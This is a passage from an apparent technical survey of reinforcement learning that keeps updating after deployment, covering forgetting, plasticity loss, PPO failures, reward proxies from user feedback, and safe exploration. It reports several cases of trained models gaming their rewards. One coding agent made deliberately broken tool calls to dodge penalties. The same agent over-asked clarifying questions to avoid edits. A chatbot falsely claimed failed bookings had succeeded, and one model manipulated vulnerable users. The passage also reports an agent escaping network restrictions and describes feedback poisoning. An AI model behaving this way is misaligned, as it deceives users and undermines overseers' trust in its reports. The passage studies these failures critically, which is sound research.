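Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to what they call *measurable deployment*, where the environment is too complex for the learner to find the best policy with its limited capacity, computing power and time, but a reward signal remains available after release. They reason that if no policy within reach is optimal, a learner that stops learning gives up reward it could have earned. The code editor fits this description because programmers keep accepting and rejecting suggestions, but a checkers program that has solved the game doesn't, because further learning can't improve its play.

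They identify four sources of change after deployment:

| Source of change | Example |
|---|---|
| The policy's own actions | A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what users like |
| The environment | Seasons, ageing hardware and market shifts |
| The goal | A new regulation changes what the operator wants to reward |
| New situations | Rare events that never occurred during training |

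Some of these are better reasons for live learning than others. Ageing hardware is a good one, because live data reflect the wear as it develops. A new goal is a weaker one, because it usually comes from people, who can change the reward, retrain the policy and test it before release. A rare disaster provides no live data until the harm has happened. When the policy's own actions change users' tastes, live learning can keep up with the change but can also push it further.

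Behdin and colleagues test the second source in a simulation called Rusting Pendulum, where a learner applies torque to a hinged rod to raise it and keep it upright. Friction at the joint grows roughly with the square of time, so torques that once raised the rod become too weak. The learner updates throughout a single episode of 250,000 steps, and they compare it with copies of its policy saved every 30,000 steps and run without updates. The later copies did as well as the continual learner on an ordinary pendulum, but on the rusting one the copies got worse while the continual learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The same trend appeared in 30 runs.

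The gap depends on how much the friction grows between copies. If friction starts near zero and increases exactly with the square of time, it rises by about 4% of its final value between steps 30,000 and 60,000, and by about 22% between steps 210,000 and 240,000. More frequent copies would have been less out of date. The experiment doesn't vary the interval between copies, and it has no comparison policy that must pass a test before taking control.

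The learner in this experiment also isn't an actor-critic. It uses Sarsa(λ), which learns action values and has no separate actor. Its value function is linear with fixed features, so it can't deteriorate the way neural networks do.

### Forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting* occurs when training on new data overwrites what a network learned before. *Teaching AI to learn*, a piece of journalism from Transformer, explains that a network's knowledge is spread across all its weights, so changing them for a new task can erase what it learned for an old one. This is one reason developers usually freeze a language model's weights at release. The article warns that if a model updated on every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily corrupt it, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its initial training. Each update to Cursor's Tab model uses millions of requests, which makes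 the model harder for one user to corrupt but doesn't prevent forgetting.

On-policy learning makes a policy more likely to forget how to handle rare situations. Suppose 0.1% of the code editor's requests involve an old programming language. Updates from the other 99.9% keep changing the shared weights, and there are few samples to correct any damage to suggestions in the old language. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a related effect in language models trained on problems with checkable answers. Learning to solve some problems left the models able to solve fewer of the others, and on-policy sampling mostly reinforced solutions to problems they could already solve.

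A common remedy is to mix old data with the new. In PPO, however, the old data are off-policy, so mixing them in brings back the problems of stale data.

### Loss of plasticity

*Loss of plasticity* is damage to a network's ability to learn, caused by long training. A network can normally relearn something it has forgotten, but one with this damage can't.

One cause is units that stop responding to their inputs. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,\ 2x-3)$ and its input $x$ always lies between 0 and 1. The sum is never above −1, so the output is always zero. The output would still be zero after a small change to the unit's weights, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change them. Researchers call such a unit dead or dormant.

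Another symptom is that the *rank* of the network's representation falls. The rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's outputs vary. If a layer has 256 units but 99% of the variation lies along three directions, the policy effectively chooses actions based on three numbers. States that differ only in other ways get almost the same action probabilities.

The best-known demonstration in reinforcement learning is in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). They used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk forwards. Every 2 million steps, they drew a new coefficient of friction between the robot's feet and the floor, from 0.02 to 2.00. Across 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change in friction and then got worse and worse.

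The ant also trained with constant friction for 50 million steps. Average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had gone dormant and its rank had fallen sharply. The environment hadn't changed, but a learner's improving policy keeps changing its training data, which may be enough to cause the damage.

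Experiments on these robots typically stop at about 3 million steps, so a standard benchmark would not have shown the collapse. A live trial can also end before a collapse appears. OnRL, the video-call learner, makes 20 decisions a second, so it would need about 42 hours of calls to reach 3 million. Users in its trial made under four hours of calls each on average, although the daily averaging passed some of each user's training on to others. Its small network might fail much later than the ant's, or never, but the trial was too short to tell.

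### How collapse defeats PPO's clip

A policy trained with PPO can collapse even though PPO's clip is supposed to keep each update small. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five runs per setting. Each robot was tested with two types of unit, making eight robot tasks. The rank of the actor's representation declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot tasks, and performance collapsed in three games and on three of the four robots. Collapse came earlier when PPO made more passes over each batch, so operators who do this to get more out of scarce user data may face the same risk.

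Shared parameters can push a probability past the clip range in any network, but Moalla and colleagues found that the overshoot became much more severe when the representation was poor. When the representation has few independent directions left, an update for one state also changes the policy in others. Suppose only one unit in the last layer still responds. It outputs 1 in comments and 2 after brackets, and the policy shows suggestions half the time in both. The clip lets the probability in comments rise from 0.50 to 0.60, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Because the unit's output is twice as large after brackets, the odds there are multiplied by $1.5^2 = 2.25$. The probability rises to 0.69, which makes the importance weight 1.38, well above the nominal ceiling of 1.2.

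The collapsed policies had high entropy but gave nearly the same action probabilities in every state. An operator who monitored only average entropy could mistake this for healthy exploration. Comparing the action probabilities across states would reveal the fault. Monitoring the critic might miss it, because in the game Phoenix the critic's rank was still high when the actor collapsed.

These experiments used fairly small networks without normalization layers or penalties on large weights. They show that PPO can fail in this way, but they don't show how often larger production models fail like this.

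### Resets, penalties and optimizer settings

Dohare and colleagues proposed *continual backpropagation*, which resets a few little-used units during training. It measures a unit's usefulness by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average of the product. At intervals, it picks the least useful unit, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. In the ant experiments, this replaced about one unit per 256-unit layer every 39 updates. Units less than 10,000 updates old were exempt, so that new ones had time to become useful.

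This repair could make forgetting worse in a live service. The running average covers roughly the last 100 updates, so a unit that matters only on New Year's Eve would look useless in June. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that the method considers only current data and doesn't address forgetting.

Another repair, *L2 regularization*, penalizes large weights. It prevented the collapse on the ant, but only with a penalty so strong that the policy stopped improving at a mediocre level. Adding continual backpropagation allowed a penalty one-tenth as large and gave better results, though they were sensitive to how often units were replaced.

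The third repair changes Adam, the optimizer that PPO normally uses. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With standard settings, the first average covers about 10 updates and the second about 1,000. Suppose the gradient has been steady at 1 and then a single gradient is 100. The first average rises to 10.9 and the second to 11.0, whose square root is 3.3, so the step is 3.3 times its usual size. If both averages cover about 100 updates, the step is only 0.2 times its usual size. Setting the averages this way delayed the ant's collapse but didn't prevent it. Moalla and colleagues also found a similar change insufficient in their games.

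Moalla and colleagues had more success with a penalty on how much an update changes the inputs to the network's hidden units, which extends the idea of a trust region to the representation. The penalty eliminated the collapse in two of the games. They also found that sharing most layers between the actor and critic helped in games with frequent rewards but was harmful when rewards were rare, because the critic's representation collapsed and caused the actor's to collapse too. A live service whose reward arrives once a session may therefore be safer with separate networks.

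### Newer results

Some of these repairs may work because they keep the policy more random, rather than for the reason their designers thought. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, reran the ant experiment with 100 random seeds. For continuous actions such as motor torques, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve whose width, $\sigma$, sets how random the policy is. In the reruns, reward and $\sigma$ collapsed together, and the repairs that worked best kept $\sigma$ higher.

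Grieco and colleagues proved, under some technical conditions, that the expected gradient grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ and the sharpness of the objective at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about 10 times as large and the objective about 100 times as sharp, so a step size that was stable early in training can become far too large. Shrinking the step size in proportion to $\sigma^2$ prevented the collapse, but reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the successful repairs.

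Standard PPO then ran with the same schedule of $\sigma$ as the L2 run, but without the penalty on weights, and earned comparable rewards. The final comparison switched off action randomness. Standard PPO and the L2 run were equivalent, and continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower. This reverses the original ranking, which was based on policies with different amounts of randomness.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that $\sigma$ alone can fully explain why the repairs work, but their evidence supports this only for Gaussian policies on one benchmark. Too little randomness can't explain the collapses that Moalla and colleagues found in Atari games when policy entropy was high.

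They also tested a simple repair, resetting $\sigma$ to its starting value, on a robot arm. After training a policy in simulation, they locked the arm's base joint and continued training. With the reset, the policy solved the altered task within 100 iterations, while policies without it lagged behind. On a physical arm with 50 targets, the reset policy scored 0.045 on a measure of accuracy, compared with about −0.01 for the others. But they tested only one policy per method, and all training took place in simulation. In a live system, the same reset would make the policy act much more randomly just after something had broken.

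Instability in the critic can be a bigger problem than plasticity loss. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions of soft actor-critic learners on three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, but in the most difficult noisy settings the dominant failure was instability in the critic's TD learning. Live data are noisy too, so preserving plasticity may not be enough to keep learning stable in a live system.

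Larger networks seem to keep their ability to learn for longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on repeated cycles of eight languages, with 40 billion tokens per cycle. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The smallest models, with 5 and 12 million parameters, began to learn it more slowly right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million did so only after the seventh. All the models, up to 314 million parameters, eventually learned it more slowly. Doubling the parameters less than doubled the time before this decline. The models were not trained with reinforcement learning, and they were far smaller than today's commercial models.

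*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that language models became hard to improve with reinforcement learning after too much fine-tuning on example answers. Their gradients were large but produced little useful change in the weights. The paper proposes blending the over-trained model with the original one and resetting selected neurons.

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) offers a more general explanation. If a network's output is 100 times as sensitive in one direction as in another, a step size small enough for the first direction makes progress in the second only 1% as fast. The paper's optimizer, AdamO, evens out these differences by keeping each layer from stretching or shrinking signals too much. It matched or beat earlier methods on benchmarks designed to cause plasticity loss, but those benchmarks don't show whether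 it can keep a live service learning for years.

### Is continued updating safer?

Behdin and colleagues accept that a fixed policy is easier to test, but argue that it either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, which has its own risks. They also cite research on safe reinforcement learning as evidence that safety requires adaptation.

This reply shows that freezing a policy indefinitely can be dangerous, but not that untested updates are safer. Rusting Pendulum compares updating with not updating, but an operator can also test each update before deploying it. Updating can also be less safe than freezing. In the ant experiment with constant friction, a copy frozen at 3 million steps would have kept walking, while the learner that kept updating ended up failing in every episode.

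The argument also depends on a reward that the operator can trust. Behdin and colleagues say this explicitly and acknowledge that a degrading sensor could corrupt the learning signal. If rust had affected the pendulum's angle sensor as well as its joint, the continual learner might have learned to hold the rod at the wrong angle. They list click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback, but a service can record all three accurately without measuring what its users need.

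They also concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate learning rule. They object that people usually decide when to retrain, which limits the system to what those people know. An automated system could decide when to train and still have to pass a test before each release. Because it would never stop learning, it would meet their definition of a continual learner without updating in place.

Their practical advice is more cautious than their reply to the objection. Besides monitoring and fallback policies, they suggest that developers disturb rewards and observations before deployment to see how the learner responds. They describe the aim as making "adaptation safer than stagnation", which implies that adaptation isn't automatically safer.

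The harm from delaying an update for testing depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose a frozen suggestion model's acceptance rate falls by 2 percentage points a month. Delaying each update by five hours for testing would then lower the rate by about 0.014 points, which is tiny compared with the damage a faulty release could do. In a video call, network conditions can change within seconds, and a five-hour test would finish long after the call had ended. OnRL could still have tested its daily averaged model before each morning's release, leaving only the adjustments within a call untested.

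## User feedback and reward errors in live learning

A live learner can have an accurate critic, small updates and a healthy network and still make its service worse, because the reward it optimizes is only a proxy for what users need. Users also react only to the actions the policy takes, so the data contain no rewards for the alternatives. A deployed policy can also change its users, including the feedback they give later.

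### Farewells that earned hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of optimizing a chatbot for a reward that real users supply. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. Hearts looked like a good measure of satisfaction, because new users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week when the share of replies they marked with hearts was 10 percentage points higher.

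The researchers used logged conversations to train a reward model to predict heart reactions. They then trained a language model on that prediction, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. This wasn't live learning, because the reactions were logged beforehand, but they tested each version on real users with at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
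|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The version with the highest weight earned about 280 more hearts per million replies than the baseline, and about 20,800 more replies per million contained "bye". Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and the model learned to end conversations. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

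The reward model predicted hearts well across ten earlier chatbots that had not been trained to earn them. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using it as a release gate, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The version that kept saying goodbye would have scored highest on a gate that used predicted hearts alone.

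### Cursor's live loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains it on live use. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. Engineers then run the new checkpoint through test suites, including CursorBench, a private set of tasks from their own coding sessions. If they find no significant regressions, they deploy the checkpoint.

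An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first measure also depends on which edits the agent attempts. Suppose an agent attempts 100 edits, and users keep 80% of the 50 easy ones and 30% of the 50 hard ones, or 55% overall. If the agent declines five of the hard requests, users keep 53.5 of 95 edits, or 56.3%. That is a relative rise of 2.4%, about the size of Cursor's result, though no edit has improved. There's no evidence that this explains Cursor's figure, and the fall in dissatisfied messages is evidence against it, but Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits.

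Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says a later version was trained in simulated coding sessions with a policy gradient method that is close to GRPO and has no critic. The model makes a fixed number of attempts at each task, compares their rewards and never trains on the same task twice. Unlike GRPO, the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

A KL penalty limits how far the model drifts. For each sample, Cursor estimates the divergence as $-\log r$, where $r$ is a ratio of two models' probabilities for that sample. A popular alternative, $(r-1)-\log r$, is less noisy when the models are similar, but a single sample with $r = 100$ adds 94 to this estimate and −4.6 to Cursor's.

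Cursor's live loop may use a different method, because a live request normally produces only one attempt.

### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through tool calls, such as commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept it from ever receiving a negative reward on those tasks.

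The baseline, the average reward that the learner subtracts to get an advantage, probably explains how Composer learned to make broken calls that never appear in its training data. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and Composer succeeds on 70% of all tasks. The average reward is then 0.4. On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6 and an average advantage of −1.0, so training makes attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all actions must sum to one, broken calls become more likely.

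Discarding an example in effect gives it an advantage of zero, the same as an average result. A broken call is therefore preferable when, and only when, a task has a below-average chance of success. Computing the baseline from several attempts at the same task would remove this incentive, because the valid attempts would have an average advantage of zero, but in live use there is usually only one attempt at each task.

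Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, but they don't say how they found it. With this fix, a broken call on the hard task in the example has an advantage of −1.4, worse than the −1.0 for an honest attempt.

### Clarifying questions

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were useful, since a good agent should check ambiguous requests. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues say that the editing rate would have fallen sharply if they hadn't intervened.

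A simplified reward shows why the optimizer wasn't at fault. Suppose a kept edit earns +1, a reverted edit earns −1, and a question earns 0. If the user keeps an edit with probability $q$, editing has an expected reward of $2q-1$, so asking is better whenever $q$ is below 0.5. In the same mix of requests as before, half are easy, with $q = 0.8$, and half are hard, with $q = 0.3$. Editing every time earns an average of 0.1. Asking on all the hard requests raises the average to 0.3 and halves the number of edits.

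Whether users are better off depends on how much a bad edit harms them. If they can undo one with a single click, the true harm might be 0.2 instead of 1. A hard edit would then be worth $0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ to the user, more than a question that only delays the work, so the reward would have tripled while the service got worse.

In this simplified scheme, a tenth question is penalized no more than the first, which is one way an incentive could fail to reverse. Jackson and colleagues don't explain the actual quirk. They caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, then changed the reward until the rate was stable.

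Penalizing questions is an obvious fix, but the operator has to choose the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, Composer should edit whenever $2q - 1 > -0.5$, that is, when $q$ is above 25%. Too large a penalty would make it guess when a request is unclear.

### How a reward for caution can backfire

Controlled experiments show how sensitive this choice can be. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave learners a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a fixed amount $c$ for a safe *fallback*, such as admitting they don't know an answer. Adding 1 to the rewards in the Composer example and halving them gives the same scheme with $c = 0.5$. A fallback has a higher expected reward than an attempt when the chance of success is below $c$.

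In their first task, a small network had to find its way through a maze within 50 steps. It could instead walk down a clear passage to a safe square. Every maze was solvable, so the best possible policy would always reach the goal. At the start of training, the network solved roughly a fifth of them. These results are for leave-one-out REINFORCE:

| Reward for the safe square | Outcome |
|---|---|
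| 0.1 | The policy stops using the safe square and makes many errors |
| 0.2 | The policy solves some mazes but soon stops improving |
| 0.3 or more | The policy always goes to the safe square |

At $c = 0.4$, an attempt was worth about 0.2 at first, so the early updates correctly favoured the safe square. But once the policy stopped attempting mazes, it could no longer get better at them. GRPO collapsed in the same way, and adding an entropy bonus did not prevent the collapse with either method.

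The collapse is hard to undo because the gradient shrinks as the policy becomes nearly deterministic. If a policy attempts the maze with probability $a$, the gradient that could raise $a$ is proportional to $a(1-a)$, so it is about 25 times smaller at $a = 0.01$ than at $a = 0.5$. Even if attempts would now succeed 90% of the time, the policy would return to them very slowly.

Arora and colleagues replaced the expected reward with

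$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The slope of $\log p_S$ is $1/p_S$, so the push towards success gets stronger as success becomes rarer and offsets the fading gradient. In the game Minesweeper, a language model trained this way with $c = 0.5$ won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model with no reward for caution won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Leave-one-out REINFORCE with the same $c$ won no games and hit no mines, because it always played safe.

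This remedy would be hard to use with live feedback because it relies on many attempts at the same task. With 16 or 32 attempts instead of 64, it also collapsed in the maze at $c = 0.8$. Another option is to keep adjusting $c$ to stay below the current success rate. That worked better than a fixed reward in the maze, but on mathematics problems one model's fallback rate rose to about 30% and then suddenly fell below 0.5%. An operator should therefore keep watching the behaviour even if it settles after one reward adjustment.

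### Feedback only on actions taken

A code editor gets feedback when a programmer rejects a poor suggestion, but it gets none when it shows nothing, whether the programmer was working smoothly or had been stuck for ten minutes. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this *selective feedback* and warn that using visible acceptance as the reward favours moments when users readily accept help, and may overlook other people who would have benefited.

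For example, suppose programmers would accept 90% of suggestions at 200 moments and 50% at another 300. Showing suggestions only at the first 200 gives an accept rate of 90% and 180 accepted suggestions. Showing them at all 500 gives 330 accepted suggestions, but the rate falls to 66%. An operator who rewarded the accept rate would choose the first policy. The running example's reward avoids this mistake because both groups' accept rates are above its 25% threshold. However, it scores every silence as zero, so it doesn't penalize failing to help someone who was stuck.

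Exploration can show how often programmers would accept suggestions at moments when the system otherwise stays silent, but not how much they needed them. To find that out, the operator would have to ask the programmers or measure something else, such as how long the task took.

Feedback can also overrepresent some people. Users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts to only one reply in a thousand, and those hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users also rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalized correct ones. Han and colleagues tried filtering the training data to remove this bias, but it had little effect, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

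### When the policy changes the data

An operator might hope that retraining on fresh data will correct a reward's side effects. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied when this works. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Let $D(\theta)$ be the data that result from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the model's error. Two kinds of model are then worth distinguishing:

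$$\theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{opt}} \in \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when each model is measured on the data it produces.

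The code editor shows how different the two can be. Suppose programmers tire of suggestions, so that if the editor shows them at a share $s$ of moments, the accept rate is $0.45 - 0.30s$. With the running example's reward, the average reward per moment is

$$s(0.45 - 0.30s - 0.25) = s(0.20 - 0.30s).$$

If the editor always shows suggestions, programmers accept only 15% of them, and retraining on that data produces a policy that shows none. After a break from constant suggestions, programmers accept about 45% of the few still shown for exploration, so the next retraining turns suggestions back on everywhere. Each policy fits the data it was trained on, but the service keeps switching between the two.

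A policy that shows suggestions at two-thirds of moments is stable because the accept rate is then 25%, and neither showing more nor showing fewer looks better in the data. An operator who saw the service settle there could easily assume it was working well, but the average reward is zero, the same as with the feature switched off. The best policy shows suggestions at one-third of moments, where programmers accept 35% and the average reward is 0.033.

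Perdomo and colleagues give restrictive conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model with nearly the lowest possible error. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), when a model strongly affects the data, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute. The paper shows that online learners with low regret (those that do nearly as well as the best fixed model in hindsight) reach a form of stability however the population responds. Stability doesn't guarantee a good service, as the code editor example shows.

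A learner with a critic could find the better policy if the state recorded how many suggestions the programmer had recently seen. The critic would learn that each extra suggestion lowers later rewards. This is an advantage over a bandit learner, which treats the accept rate as fixed. But a learner that can predict how its actions affect later rewards can also raise those rewards by changing people in ways they wouldn't want.

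Krueger and colleagues (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. These can include changes in who uses the service. Suppose 40% of an editor's users accept 90% of suggestions without much thought, while the other 60% are careful and accept 30%. If poor suggestions lead 5% of the remaining careful users to leave each week, the accept rate rises from 54% to 62% in ten weeks, even though the suggestions are no better and about a quarter of all users have left.

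The choice of reward determines whether training encourages this shift. A one-step learner can cause the shift by accident, but its updates don't reward the result. A learner that maximizes the accept rate over a longer horizon is rewarded for driving careful users away. If the reward is instead the total number of accepted suggestions, driving them away lowers the reward by about 13%.

### Simulated users who reward manipulation

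Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user feedback could teach a language model to manipulate people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had it talk with users simulated by other language models. In each round, they labelled the conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down, trained the model on the labels and used the updated model for the next round.

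The four settings covered 128,000 opening situations. In one, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In others, it learned to encourage drug use and theft, or to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

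In the first experiments, every simulated user could be manipulated into giving good feedback. The researchers then reduced the share of such users to 2% in the therapy setting. The model learned to identify these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

When user feedback is the reward, a model can earn more by giving harmful answers only to vulnerable users than by giving everyone good answers. For example, a harmful answer might earn +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, while a good answer earns 0 from a vulnerable user and +1 from anyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, good answers for everyone earn an average of 0.98, and harmful answers for everyone earn −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each the answer it rewards and earn 1.00. The gain over consistently good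 behaviour is only 0.02, which an operator could easily miss in a chart of the reward.

Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. Adding safety data, even up to 75% of the training set, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant learned instead to talk people out of making the booking.

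The main weakness of this evidence is that it includes no real users. Language models played the users by following prompts, some of which the researchers acknowledged were unrealistic. The harm also didn't increase noticeably when the researchers extended training to conversations of up to ten steps, though they attributed this to an unstable training method.

Later studies have used data from real services. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned something much milder than the manipulation in these simulations. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. They trained a value model on real conversations to predict 39 behaviours, such as whether the user would agree, gain an insight or come back within a few days. They used this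 model to pick the best of several candidate replies in conversations with a simulated user.

In a study by Zhu and colleagues, choosing replies only for user agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that a balanced mix of 26 signals produced. Replies chosen for signals such as agreement also made users write shorter messages. Users showed less distress, so an operator who tracked retention and distress would have seen both improve, but Zhu and colleagues interpret the drop in distress as users disclosing less, not feeling better.

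The balanced mix avoided these problems when the researchers used it to choose between replies. But when they trained the model on the same mix with GRPO, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much useful content, and users disengaged more and gained fewer insights. A reward can therefore be safe for choosing among ordinary replies but unsafe for training a policy that can learn to produce very different ones.

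The company deployed a policy trained on fixed pairs of better and worse replies, and reports that the policy improved retention in a live A/B test. Retention is a proxy for whether a mental-health service helps its users. The researchers could not measure changes in depression symptoms at that scale, although they cite earlier work that links use of the service to improvement.

### Deliberate poisoning

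Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. Williams and colleagues list this among the reasons feedback can be unreliable, and note that a user could train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with a particular profile. Han and colleagues describe real feedback as occasionally adversarial, and they left such examples in the training data.

There is little public evidence that anyone has changed a live learner's policy this way. Jackson and colleagues report no attack on Composer. But operators may not notice attacks or may choose not to publish them, so the lack of reports is weak reassurance.

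A large volume of traffic protects common situations much better than rare ones. If attackers send 100,000 requests during an update cycle with 25 million genuine ones, they supply about 0.4% of the data. But if all their requests use a programming language that accounts for only 0.1% of genuine requests, they supply 80% of the data for that language. Sparse feedback is also easier to distort. At Meta's rate, a million replies receive about 1,000 hearts, so 1,000 false ones would double the number of positive examples.

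### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live learning gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, because it can exploit any fault in how feedback is collected or processed. However, they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and are "less forgiving". Each attempted hack therefore helps to reveal a fault in the system.

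They assume that the reward captures what users want, but Composer's two hacks arose because it didn't. Programmers may well have noticed the broken tool calls, but the training system discarded those examples, so no complaint about them could lower the reward. Programmers could also see the extra questions, but the reward didn't penalize Composer for asking them. Engineers found that problem by monitoring the editing rate.

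Monitoring also works in simulators. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal. Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct such behaviour. Real users provide more information, but someone still has to look for the problem and change the reward.

Users' reactions can stop a hack without that help only if users notice the harm, dislike it, and respond in a way that lowers the reward. Code that doesn't run meets all three conditions, since the programmer will probably revert it within minutes. Cursor's claim is most convincing for faults like this, which make up much of what a coding agent can get wrong.

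User feedback is a weaker check on harms that users can't see. Simulated travellers gave good feedback for bookings that didn't exist. In real code, an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the codebase for months, and Cursor's first measure would count it as a success. A larger batch wouldn't help, because the flawed edit and a sound one get the same reward.

When users like a harmful behaviour, their reactions strengthen it, and more live feedback makes the problem worse. Meta's users gave more hearts to the chatbot that kept ending conversations. Flattery can also win approval, as OpenAI found before it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025.

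Longer tasks could help users notice some harms they currently miss. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before returning to the user. The user would then judge finished work, which is a better test of whether the agent was useful. But users would give feedback less often, and a five-hour cycle that trained only on completed tasks would miss many of the long ones, where hidden mistakes have time to appear.

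## Safe exploration

To improve, a learner has to try actions whose outcomes are uncertain, and in a live system each trial affects a real user or machine. Exploration can have real effects even before a model's release. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and reached outside systems.

In the code editor, a bad trial wastes a second of a programmer's time. A bad trial can do more damage in a *load balancer*, which assigns each incoming request to a server, because a request sent to a busy server delays every request behind it. Suppose an operator wants a learner to run the load balancer without letting any server's queue exceed 100 requests.

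### When the policy has to be safe

"Safe" can mean that the final policy respects a limit, that the average violation rate during training stays below some threshold, or that no decision ever breaks the limit. Suppose the learner exceeds a response-time limit on 5% of decisions in its first week and never again. Its final policy is safe, and its average violation rate after ten weeks is 0.5%, which would satisfy a threshold of 1%. It still fails the third definition, because some users had slow responses in the first week.

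In live learning, the safety of the final policy is a weak standard because no policy is final until the operator stops the updates. Most operators would want safety at every step, but guaranteeing it usually requires a model of how the system behaves. Without one, a learner can at most make violations unlikely. In a service that makes a million decisions an hour, a one-in-a-million chance of violation per decision still means about one violation an hour.

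### Limits on average cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* has a cost as well as the usual reward. Here the cost $c_t$ is 1 when a queue is over the limit and 0 otherwise. The learner maximizes expected return $J_R$ while keeping expected cost $J_C$ at or below a limit $d$.

The Lagrangian version of PPO turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable price $\kappa$. It trains a second critic for costs, replaces the advantage with $A_R - \kappa A_C$, and applies the usual clipped update. After each batch, it changes the price:

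$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \kappa + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

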